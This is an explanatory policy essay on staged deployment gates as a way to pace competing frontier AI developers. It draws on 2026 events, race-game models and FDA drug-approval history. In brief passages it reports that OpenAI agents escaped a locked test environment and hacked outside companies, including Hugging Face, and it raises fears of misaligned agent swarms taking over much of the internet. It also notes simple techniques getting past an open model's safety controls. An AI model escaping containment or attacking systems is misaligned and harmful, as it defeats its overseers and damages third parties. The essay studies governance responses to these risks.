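# Staged deployment gates as a way to pace competing AI developers

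## What a deployment gate is and what pacing means

A staged deployment gate is a point in the development or release of an AI model that its developer may not pass until someone has carried out a specified evaluation and judged the result. Other industries used such gates long before AI. In the United States, a drug company may not sell a new medicine until a federal agency has reviewed the trials and approved it, and aircraft makers work under a similar rule. During 2026, lawmakers, researchers and the heads of several AI companies took up the idea for AI, partly to catch dangerous models and partly for pacing, which means deliberately moderating how fast AI capabilities advance without halting them.

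On September 28, 2026, a model called GPT-6.1 Astra was at such a point. OpenAI had built it but decided to hold it back because its own researchers had raised security concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI still had to weigh that gain against the model's unauthorized behavior. The news came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, according to *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (AFP, 2026).

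OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and interpreted the results itself, and it was not legally required to wait. The proposals for mandatory gates would take away the choice of whether to wait from every company that builds frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability at the time.

### The parts of a gate

Two rules that both go by the name of "testing before release" can have very little in common. The differences lie in seven parts.

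The trigger determines which models must stop at the gate. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed a trigger in June 2026. According to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), a summary of his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his gate would apply to frontier models above a compute threshold, meaning a set amount of computation. Officials can check whether a model exceeds the threshold before anyone tests it. But computation is only a rough measure of capability, so a developer that learns to get the same capability from less computation can stay below the threshold.

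The action a gate holds back can be further training, internal deployment (the developer's use of its own model, above all for AI research), release to a limited group, or release to everyone. OpenAI restrained its Astra models at several of these points within two months. In August it said that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in the model, paused some work, and slowed development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On September 1 it announced that it would limit access to the most advanced hacking-related features (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). Restricting access is a first step in staged release, in which successively larger groups get a model, with checks between the steps. In late September OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models, and a week later it held back GPT-6.1. Customers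 would have noticed only the limits on access and the holding back of GPT-6.1.

The evidence is commonly either a set of test results or a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that a particular model will not do serious harm if its developer uses it in a particular way. Amodei's June proposal would have outside testers examine four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the model, and the automation of AI research. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes a regime in which a company must convince third-party auditors that its model will neither cause harm nor escape human control.

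Someone has to judge that evidence, whether the developer, an outside evaluator or a government agency. Under approval regulation, which is familiar from drugs, an agency reviews the required tests and nobody may sell or use the product without its permission.

The burden of proof decides what happens when the evidence is unclear, as evidence about a new model usually is. A finding of "cannot rule out", as in OpenAI's August statement, is reason enough to keep the gate shut if the developer must show that its model is safe enough, but the gate opens if the government must show that the model is too dangerous. Two regimes could therefore use identical tests and reach opposite decisions.

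The review clock is the deadline for the judge's decision, along with the rule for what happens if the judge misses it. The product may be approved automatically, or it may have to keep waiting. A short deadline with automatic approval favors the developer, and an understaffed agency will then let through models it has barely examined.

The last element of a gate is the consequence of failing it. In the regime Westover describes, a company whose argument does not convince the auditors must halt development until it has addressed their concerns. A milder rule would hold back only the model that failed and let the company train its successor. The two rules may have similar effects on safety, at least for that one model, but very different effects on pacing, because the milder rule lets development continue.

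### Gates, pauses, disclosure and speed limits

A pause stops work for a time, regardless of test results. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, put a temporary pause first among four options for American regulation because it is the simplest to carry out, though they see it as a stopgap. The government could, for instance, require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. A prohibition goes further. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gathered more than 50,000 signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". Those conditions make the ban slightly like a gate, but the text doesn't specify a test that developers could take or who would assess the results.

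A transparency duty requires a developer to publish its safety plans or report its incidents. A company that publishes alarming results has met this duty and may carry on. Some bills in Congress would rely on regular reports for continuous oversight. The policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that this can keep up, and asks in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) what might go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027.

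Leicht sorts the ways of pacing AI development into three types. Input limits reduce the resources, chiefly computing power, used to improve AI. Safety gates are standards that a developer must meet before developing further. Speed limits restrict how much progress can be made at a time.

Under an input limit described by Lifland and colleagues, companies might have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research. Nearly all the code and results of that research would be made public so that nobody could quietly use it to advance capabilities. Another of their options, closer to a speed limit, would let a company use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait of this kind for itself in November 2026, as Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*.

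If a company's model passes every test on the first day, a gate barely delays it, whereas an input limit or a speed limit still slows the company down. If the model keeps failing, the gate stays shut until the fault is repaired, but a speed limit would let the same model through once enough time had passed. A gate therefore paces developers only to the extent that its tests are hard to pass or slow to run, and the people setting the tests can't know in advance how much delay they will cause. Leicht argues that someone can want models to clear safety bars without wanting progress to slow, or can want slower progress, so that institutions have time to react, while opposing most safety rules. He concludes that lasting pacing would need all three types in sequence.

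### Why pacing became a live question in 2026

Calls to pause AI date back to 2023, but in the summer of 2026 AI developers themselves began to ask for a way to slow down. Their new reason was an incident OpenAI disclosed on July 21, in which its AI agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of acceleration, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

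A week after the disclosure, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including senior executives, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A few days later, Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 and noted that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories argued that automated AI research may speed up progress until nobody can understand or control the resulting systems, so society may need the option to buy time. They added that every company and country is under heavy competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They asked the US government to support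 an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

The letter's signers asked for the means to slow AI development but left open when to use them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stressed that the text doesn't call for a stop or a pause. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company and placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". In a comment that thezvi quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, one signer, the policy analyst Dean Ball, said that he and most of the signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than the current one. Many outsiders take "slowdown" to mean something very different.

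On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models. His first reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. He held that this had drastically sped up progress since about that summer. His second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one involved, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

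His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, and he wants government support for it.
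- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei also addressed how the extra time would be used. He thinks there was no good use for it in 2023, because the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one would behave. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believes that even one or two more years of alignment work before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. He insisted that pacing does not mean halting, and in November he again called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In September he asked that companies take adequate time to make their models safe and that third-party evaluators confirm it, which would amount to a gate if companies had to wait for that confirmation.

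Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, answered "Dario is right" (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026).

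### The case against slowing, and against gates

President Donald Trump rejected the idea the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He told reporters that the United States leads China in AI and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he said some guardrails were possible but attributed the warnings to "negative forces" raising "things that won't happen". He also said that winning would itself help to deal with the risks.

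On this view, a gate that binds only American companies gives China the lead. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers would have less worth stealing and weaker American models to distill (use the outputs of to train their own). The strength of that reply depends on how much Chinese progress relies on copying, which is hard to measure from outside.

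David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that if Anthropic and OpenAI think superintelligence is too dangerous to build, they can agree not to build it. He objected to their asking the government for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and for an approval process that would supersede product liability. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, sums up his position as trust in liability and market pressure, which he thinks already discipline the companies. The suspicion of a cartel deserves to be taken seriously, because the companies asking for common rules are the ones best able to afford them. But liability works after the harm, and compensation would come too late for the accidents that worry Amodei.

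Some of the sharpest criticism of gates comes from people who want AI to slow down much more. Westover compares a deployment gate to a plan to brake only when the car gets close to a cliff. Even a driver who knows where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected. A company can also do harm without deploying anything, if someone steals its methods and others build on them. Since nobody yet knows how to argue convincingly that a model capable of great damage is safe, he expects auditors to give way under commercial pressure, so that companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". He would prefer blunt measures now, such as banning companies from using models less than six months old for AI research.

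Almost four months earlier, on the same site, Lifland and colleagues had called a risk limit enforced by independent assessors their best guess at the ideal regime. But they too placed it last among their four options, as the one that needs the most preparation and is easiest for a government to run badly.

Whether a deployment gate slows a race between AI developers depends on what the gate covers and how developers respond. In such a race, each developer gains by being first and so is tempted to spend less time on safety. If a company must keep a finished model off the market for three months but spends that time using it to build the next one, the gate delays the release without slowing development. The race slows if the gate also covers internal use, or if rivals stop hurrying because finishing early no longer means selling early. Governments have run gates for medicines, medical devices,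 aircraft and cars for decades, and China now runs one for AI services. Their experience is the best available evidence on which outcome to expect.

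## How a gate changes a race between developers

Researchers have used small mathematical models to work out how competing developers behave when safety slows them down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that newer papers still cite, and it is clear where a gate would fit in it.

### The race model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and it chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions lower its score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

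A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ expresses how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. If µ is large, the teams are usually far apart in capability, so skimping seldom changes who wins.

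Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of watching a rival win is worth se to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds risk, at an expected cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = µ/(en), and a probability of disaster of 1 − µ/(en).

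If µ is at least en, every team chooses total safety.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so the least capable teams take the most risk. The probability of disaster is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

If all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up. It chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1 as before, because the runner-up then no longer gains by undercutting it. The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e. For larger µ, it is that expression plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

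With µ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams or increasing enmity makes disaster more likely throughout the table. Extra teams can reduce the risk, however, if µ is large and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against many others. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals', since a team that knows it is weak, or knows a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks.

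A gate sets a minimum for s. If the teams already choose more safety than the minimum, nothing changes. If they would choose less, each raises its safety to the minimum and no further, because it would still gain by going lower. With five teams, full enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, a minimum of 0.7 raises the teams' safety from 0.2 to 0.7 and cuts the probability of disaster from 80% to 30%. Every team's score falls by the same amount, so the most capable team still wins.

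The floor can raise safety even more when capabilities are public. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader would choose a safety of 0.2 if there were no floor. Under a floor of 0.5, the runner-up can't go below 0.5, so the leader can go up to 0.7 and still win.

The floor doesn't change the number of teams, their capabilities or how much they want to win. Every team that it holds back would still like to cut corners. Because a real evaluator sees test results rather than the safety level s, a team can pass the gate and keep its score by improving its results without improving its safety. The model also doesn't represent time, so it can't show whether a gate slows anyone down.

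### When a safety rule helps the racers and when it harms them

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. Careful developers spend resources on precautions and move at speed 1. Careless developers move v times as fast but lose everything with probability p. In a short race, where the final prize is worth far more than any income along the way, two careless developers do better than two careful ones if p is below 1 − 1/v. But a careless developer racing a careful one takes the whole prize, so carelessness can spread even when it leaves everyone worse off. Han and colleagues found that when developers imitate whoever is doing best, careful development prevails only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v).

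If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, the two limits are danger levels of 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, a safety rule reduces developers' average payoff. Between the limits, regulation helps because developers would all be better off careful but tend to become careless. Above 0.78, the danger is great enough that they are careful without regulation. Adding teams widens the range in which regulation helps. In a long race, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, developers may be too careful, and looser monitoring can raise the average payoff.

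These payoffs are the developers' own. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster harms other developers, but none in which it harms the public. By their measure, a rule against taking a 30% risk of disaster would be a mistake at this speed. Hardly anyone outside the race would agree, so the range in which regulation does harm must be narrower than in the model. The warning about rules for low-risk systems still holds.

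Newer models differ on whether the risk of a catastrophe that would hit everyone deters racing. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the loss from a catastrophe is the same in every player's payoff, so it cancels out and countries race even when they are likely to be ruined. That argument assumes a country faces the same chance of ruin whether or not it waits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

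In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a leading firm can reduce its own risk by waiting. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate, and disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, restraint is stable and racing at full speed is not. In between, either can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example from this middle range, a firm that slows for a while against a rival that never does earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. That 1.5% loss is enough to keep the firm racing, even though both firms would prefer joint restraint. A gate that both firms trust could help here, because each would know that the other was also waiting.

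But a gate can also make restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see each other's models only at deployment, some time after development. In the middle range, restraint survives only if this lag is short, because a long lag lets a firm that cheats build a big lead before its rival can respond. A gate that hides finished models for three months lengthens the lag, unless the evaluator tells rivals what it has seen. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information because their teams choose only once and can't respond to each other. AI developers release new models several times a year and watch one another closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's version seems more realistic.

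*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence from people playing a simplified race. Participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and their choices also depended on what their opponent had just done. A gate that delays one company much longer than another could therefore make the delayed company more reckless in work the gate doesn't cover.

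*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three AI companies that each divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Gan took the starting assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which also published the pacing options of Lifland and colleagues. In that scenario, companies racing at full speed need 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule held all three to the same research share, chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

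Developers hurry mostly because they are competing for commercial leadership. In Gan's calibration, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the accumulated hazard by at least 0.083, whereas the three companies acting together would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025. About nine-tenths of the 0.083 comes from the hope of taking commercial leadership from a rival.

Gan then raised the share of computing power that every company must spend on safety from 5% to 25%. This is the closest any of these models comes to a gate that checks safety but not speed. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 53.6%, but the companies put all their remaining computing power into capability research and raced faster, which offset part of the gain. The calculation probably exaggerates the offset because Gan's simulated companies lose nothing by abandoning their customers, while real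 companies need the revenue. Still, the result is a reason to examine how a gate affects speed as well as safety.

### Delay and rate

Suppose a new generation of models takes four months to build and three months to review at a gate. Under a release gate, the company must wait for the finished model to pass before releasing it, but can build the next one during the review. Under a development gate, the company cannot start building the next generation until the current one has passed. The table shows the month in which each generation reaches the public.

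| Generation | No gate | Release gate | Development gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 21 |
| 4 | 16 | 19 | 28 |
| 5 | 20 | 23 | 35 |
| 6 | 24 | 27 | 42 |
| 7 | 28 | 31 | 49 |

A release gate delays each model by three months, but new models still come out every four months, so by month 28 the company has built seven generations, as it would have without a gate. With a development gate, models come out every seven months, so the company completes only four generations in that time.

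The difference between the two gates grows as AI speeds up its own development. If a generation took one month to build and three months to review, a release gate would always have three models under review, and the public would be three generations behind the company's own staff. A development gate would allow one generation every four months, a quarter of the pace without it, so it would slow development most when progress was fastest. Lifland and colleagues object that fixed limits on computing power, by contrast, gain most of their time early, when models are still fairly weak and extra time is worth less.

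A gate on internal use falls between these two. The company can start on the next generation but has to build it with older tools. If that stretches development from four months to five, a new generation is ready every five months. A 14-day wait like Anthropic's would add at most half a month to each generation. Lifland and colleagues expect their nine-month version to slow progress most at high capability levels. That version would also give the public each model before the company could use it for AI research.

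*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) argues that a pacing proposal slows development only if it takes away inputs such as computing power or labor, or requires a safeguard that makes the company use them less efficiently. The paper proposes capping capability research at 15% of a company's computing power. It roughly estimates that, starting in January 2027, this would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway recursive self-improvement) by a year. A release gate doesn't directly take away any inputs if research continues during the review, but it can still slow development indirectly.

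A gate most obviously affects a developer by costing it revenue, though the loss is smaller than it looks. In the example, the company loses three months of sales at the start and then has a new model to sell every four months, as before. The loss becomes serious if a rival not subject to the gate sells a better model while the company waits.

A release gate also cuts a company off from records of customer use for three months, although use by its own staff partly makes up for the loss. Lifland and colleagues worry that companies could improve their models by training on such records, and would forbid this under their proposed limits on computing power.

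A standard that rises with capability probably matters most. If each generation has to meet a stricter test than the last, safety work takes more of the staff and chips that would otherwise go into capabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, a gate that let a model through only once safety research had caught up with it would keep released models from advancing faster than safety research. A company could keep building more advanced models behind the gate, but it would have to pay for models it couldn't sell.

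A gate that delays every company equally doesn't remove the reason to hurry. In Gan's model, a company's odds of winning the commercial prize depend only on how far it is ahead of or behind its rivals. Adding three months to every company's release date doesn't change those odds, because a company that finishes a month earlier still starts selling a month earlier. If the gate opened only on fixed dates, perhaps once a quarter, companies would have less reason to hurry, since one that narrowly beat its rival would often have to release on the same day.

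### Rivals outside the gate

The discussion so far assumes that every developer must pass the gate. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, if the gate sets a safety floor of 0.7, a team outside the gate that chooses a safety level of 0.2 has a 0.5 advantage in score over a team at the floor. With µ = 1, that is half the range of capability, so a much less capable and much less careful team can win.

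The timetable shows how quickly this could happen. A rival that is three months behind, works outside the gate and also needs four months for each generation releases its models in months 7, 11, 15 and 19.

- Under a release gate, the leader's first model also comes out in month 7, its second in month 11, and so on. The leader has no public lead left, but inside the company it is still three months ahead.
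- Under a gate on internal use that adds one month to each generation, the leader falls level in about three generations.
- Under a development gate, the two companies release the first generation together. The rival is then three months ahead on the second, six on the third and nine on the fourth.

If the gate covers both companies, the leader stays three months ahead in every case.

Three months is a realistic figure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between proprietary models and open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download and run. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and a proprietary model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model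 appears. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, was using the model through Moonshot's paid service on October 23, so counting from first access gives only 52 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, but an American gate could cover Amazon.

The gap between open-weight and closed models varies by ability. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, at the cybersecurity level that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In May, *Open-weight models*, from Barry's research group, Epoch AI, had reported an average gap of four months in general capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a cyber gap of four to seven months for somewhat older models,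 down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Public tests may make open models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the test questions were public, but eight to ten where they were private. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. A three-month release gate would use up the whole public lead on Raschka's general measure and roughly half of it on cybersecurity. The companies' internal lead could be much longer.

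### Whether copying slows the rivals too

The timetable assumes that the rival would keep its speed whatever the leader did. If Lifland and colleagues' reply is right, the rival would slow down too, because it would have less to copy.

A rival that only copies, and needs three months to reproduce each released model, would get every model three months later under a release gate than without one. The leader would keep its public lead, and its internal lead would become six months. Under a development gate, the copier would also slow to one generation every seven months, even though the gate doesn't cover it.

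Real rivals do both. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at about four to eight months, and estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. If so, Chinese developers working alone would advance at between a third and two-thirds of the current pace. In the worked example, they would need six to twelve months for each generation, while a leader behind a development gate would need seven. At worst the leader would lose a month of its lead per generation, and at best its lead would keep growing. On these numbers, the lead would last much longer than the simple timetable suggests.

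The one-year estimate is a judgment that people who favor pacing made in about a week. The distribution of chips gives it some support. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A Chinese company that couldn't learn from American models would have to make every discovery itself with far fewer chips.

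Two episodes from 2026 offer a partial test. Anthropic gave only trusted cyber defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Five months after announcing the model, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. Restricted release had not preserved the lead for long. But this isn't a clean test of copying, because Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, could have learned from another strong Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. According to Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had been publicly available since early June, about two months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

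The other episode began when American companies strengthened their defenses against distillation. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese columnist 佘 (2026) describes more than two months in which Chinese companies released only lighter models, which many people took as proof that they had depended on copying. In late October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which nearly closed the gap again. 佘 argues that this refutes the idea that Chinese models owe everything to distillation, and Moonshot credits the earlier Kimi K3 to its own architecture. Moonshot has an interest in saying so, and it may have collected American outputs before the defenses went up. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* similarly suggests that Z.ai is very good at this work because it has spent years developing the same line of models.

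Both episodes count against the strong form of the reply, in which rivals stop when the leader stops, but they are compatible with the weaker form, in which copying speeds up developers who can also make progress alone. A gate's effect also depends on how rivals copy. Distillers need access to a model's outputs, so a release gate delays them. But a thief who breaks into the company's servers can take the model before its release, and a longer review allows more time for the theft. Lifland and colleagues consider American companies far from secure against foreign governments. They suggest that slowing capabilities while quickly improving security might even leave the United States with a larger lead.

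Copying may also weaken the race at home. Gan considers an ideal case in which every company publishes its capability findings at once. Nobody can then get ahead, and the companies slow to the pace that suits them all. Real copying is slower and less complete, so a head start keeps some of its value. Still, the faster rivals copy, the less a company gains by rushing. Measures against distillation therefore protect the lead but also increase the reward for racing.

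Developers outside a gate may still take some precautions. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But in simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past those controls between 64% and 100% of the time. Once the weights are public, nobody can withdraw them or add a later stage of checks.

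Even a temporary lead can be useful. During the limited release of Mythos Preview, defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Lifland and colleagues think that slowing down within the United States alone could gain about a year of extra time at most, and that the country could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. They think an international agreement, which would apply the gate to the main rivals as well, could gain years or possibly decades.

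## Drug trials and approval in the United States since 1962

Economists have spent more than fifty years measuring how the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) gates for new medicines affected the drug industry. These gates restrict the use of a drug on people but leave the company free to look for its next drug, so they resemble a release gate more than a development gate. Drug makers also race one another to market, much as AI developers do.

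### From thalidomide to proof of efficacy

From 1938, a company had to submit a new drug to the FDA, which could reject it as unsafe. If the agency did not act within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug, according to the FDA's history of the law. The company did not have to show that the drug worked or get permission to test it on people.

The sedative thalidomide showed how dangerous that last gap was. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, most of them in Europe. The FDA had not approved it for sale, but about 20,000 Americans had taken it by 1962 in an unregulated trial, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Senator Estes Kefauver had already been investigating drug prices and advertising, but a new law had seemed unlikely. After thalidomide, Congress quickly passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments,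 and President Kennedy signed them on October 10, 1962.

The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to send the FDA their animal results and trial plans before giving it to people. They also ended automatic approval. The agency had 180 days to decide on an application, but if it missed the deadline, the drug stayed off the market. The FDA also had to review drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 to check that they worked.

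The 1962 law's requirement that drugs be proven effective greatly increased the number of tests, but it had little to do with thalidomide. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, and the older safety rule had kept it off the American market. Americans had taken it in trials, which the law addressed through its rule on permission for human trials. This matters when estimating what the law prevented, because its most expensive requirement was only loosely connected to the disaster that led to its passage.

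### The gates in order

| Gate | People exposed | Usual length | Question | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to test in humans | None yet | 30-day review | Is it reasonable to try the drug on people? | Most; the FDA rarely orders a hold |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | What dose can people tolerate, and with what side effects? | 47% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Are there signs that it works, and what else does it do? | 28% |
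| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Does it benefit patients, and does it have less common side effects? | 55% |
| Application for approval | No new group | 180 days in the 1962 law, often longer | Does all the evidence show that it is safe and effective? | 92% |
| Monitoring after sale | Several thousand in further trials, plus everyone who takes it | As long as it is on sale | Does it have rare or delayed harms? | No fixed pass mark |

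The numbers of people and the trial lengths come from FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for drug developers. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, calculated the pass rates from 10,954 programs between 2014 and 2023, each an attempt to develop one drug for one disease. Those rates still seem to hold, because Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, found no change in industry-wide success rates in the latest year.

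The FDA's guide gives a much higher Phase 1 pass rate, about 70%. Chancellor's data suggest that this figure reflects earlier trials. The rate was above 75% in 2006–08 and has since dropped below 40%, because companies now look for early signs of efficacy in Phase 1 and abandon weak drugs sooner.

A drug is given to more people only as evidence about it accumulates. At Chancellor's rates, 473 of every 1,000 drugs that enter Phase 1 would go on to Phase 2, 132 to Phase 3 and 73 to an application for approval, and 67 would reach the market. So 868 of the 933 failures would happen before Phase 3, when no more than a few hundred people have taken the drug.

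Only about six of the 933 fail at the FDA's final review. Companies abandon nearly all the others, because the results are poor or because they no longer expect the drug to sell. The final review still influences those decisions, since a company has little reason to pay for a Phase 3 trial of a drug that the FDA is likely to reject. Counting only rejections would therefore badly understate the review's effect.

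Even the largest trials miss rare harms. Suppose a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it in a trial, there is a 74% chance that none of them suffers the injury. If a million people take it after approval, it will injure about 100 of them. Monitoring after sale exists to find such harms while far fewer people have taken the drug.

The amount of evidence needed to pass the gates has changed, but their order has not. For decades the FDA read the 1962 law as requiring at least two rigorous studies, so that the second could show the first was not a fluke. At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has about one chance in 40 of looking effective in a single trial, and one in 1,600 of doing so in two. In February 2026 the agency announced that one study would be its default. AP (2026) reported that the FDA had already approved roughly 60% of first-of-a-kind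 drugs on one study over the previous five years. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center for about 20 years, expects the change to matter mainly for common diseases, because cancer and rare-disease drugs already needed only one trial.

*Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 through 2024. The number of studies behind each approval fell steadily, and from 2017 the most common number was one. Drug companies also sponsored a growing share of the studies. A gate can thus become easier to pass over time even if its name and place in the sequence stay the same.

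### Fewer new drugs, and the dispute over why

The number of new drugs fell sharply after the amendments. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs made of a compound that nobody had sold before. American and foreign companies introduced 233 in the United States from 1957 through 1961, 93 from 1962 through 1966, and 76 from 1967 through 1971.

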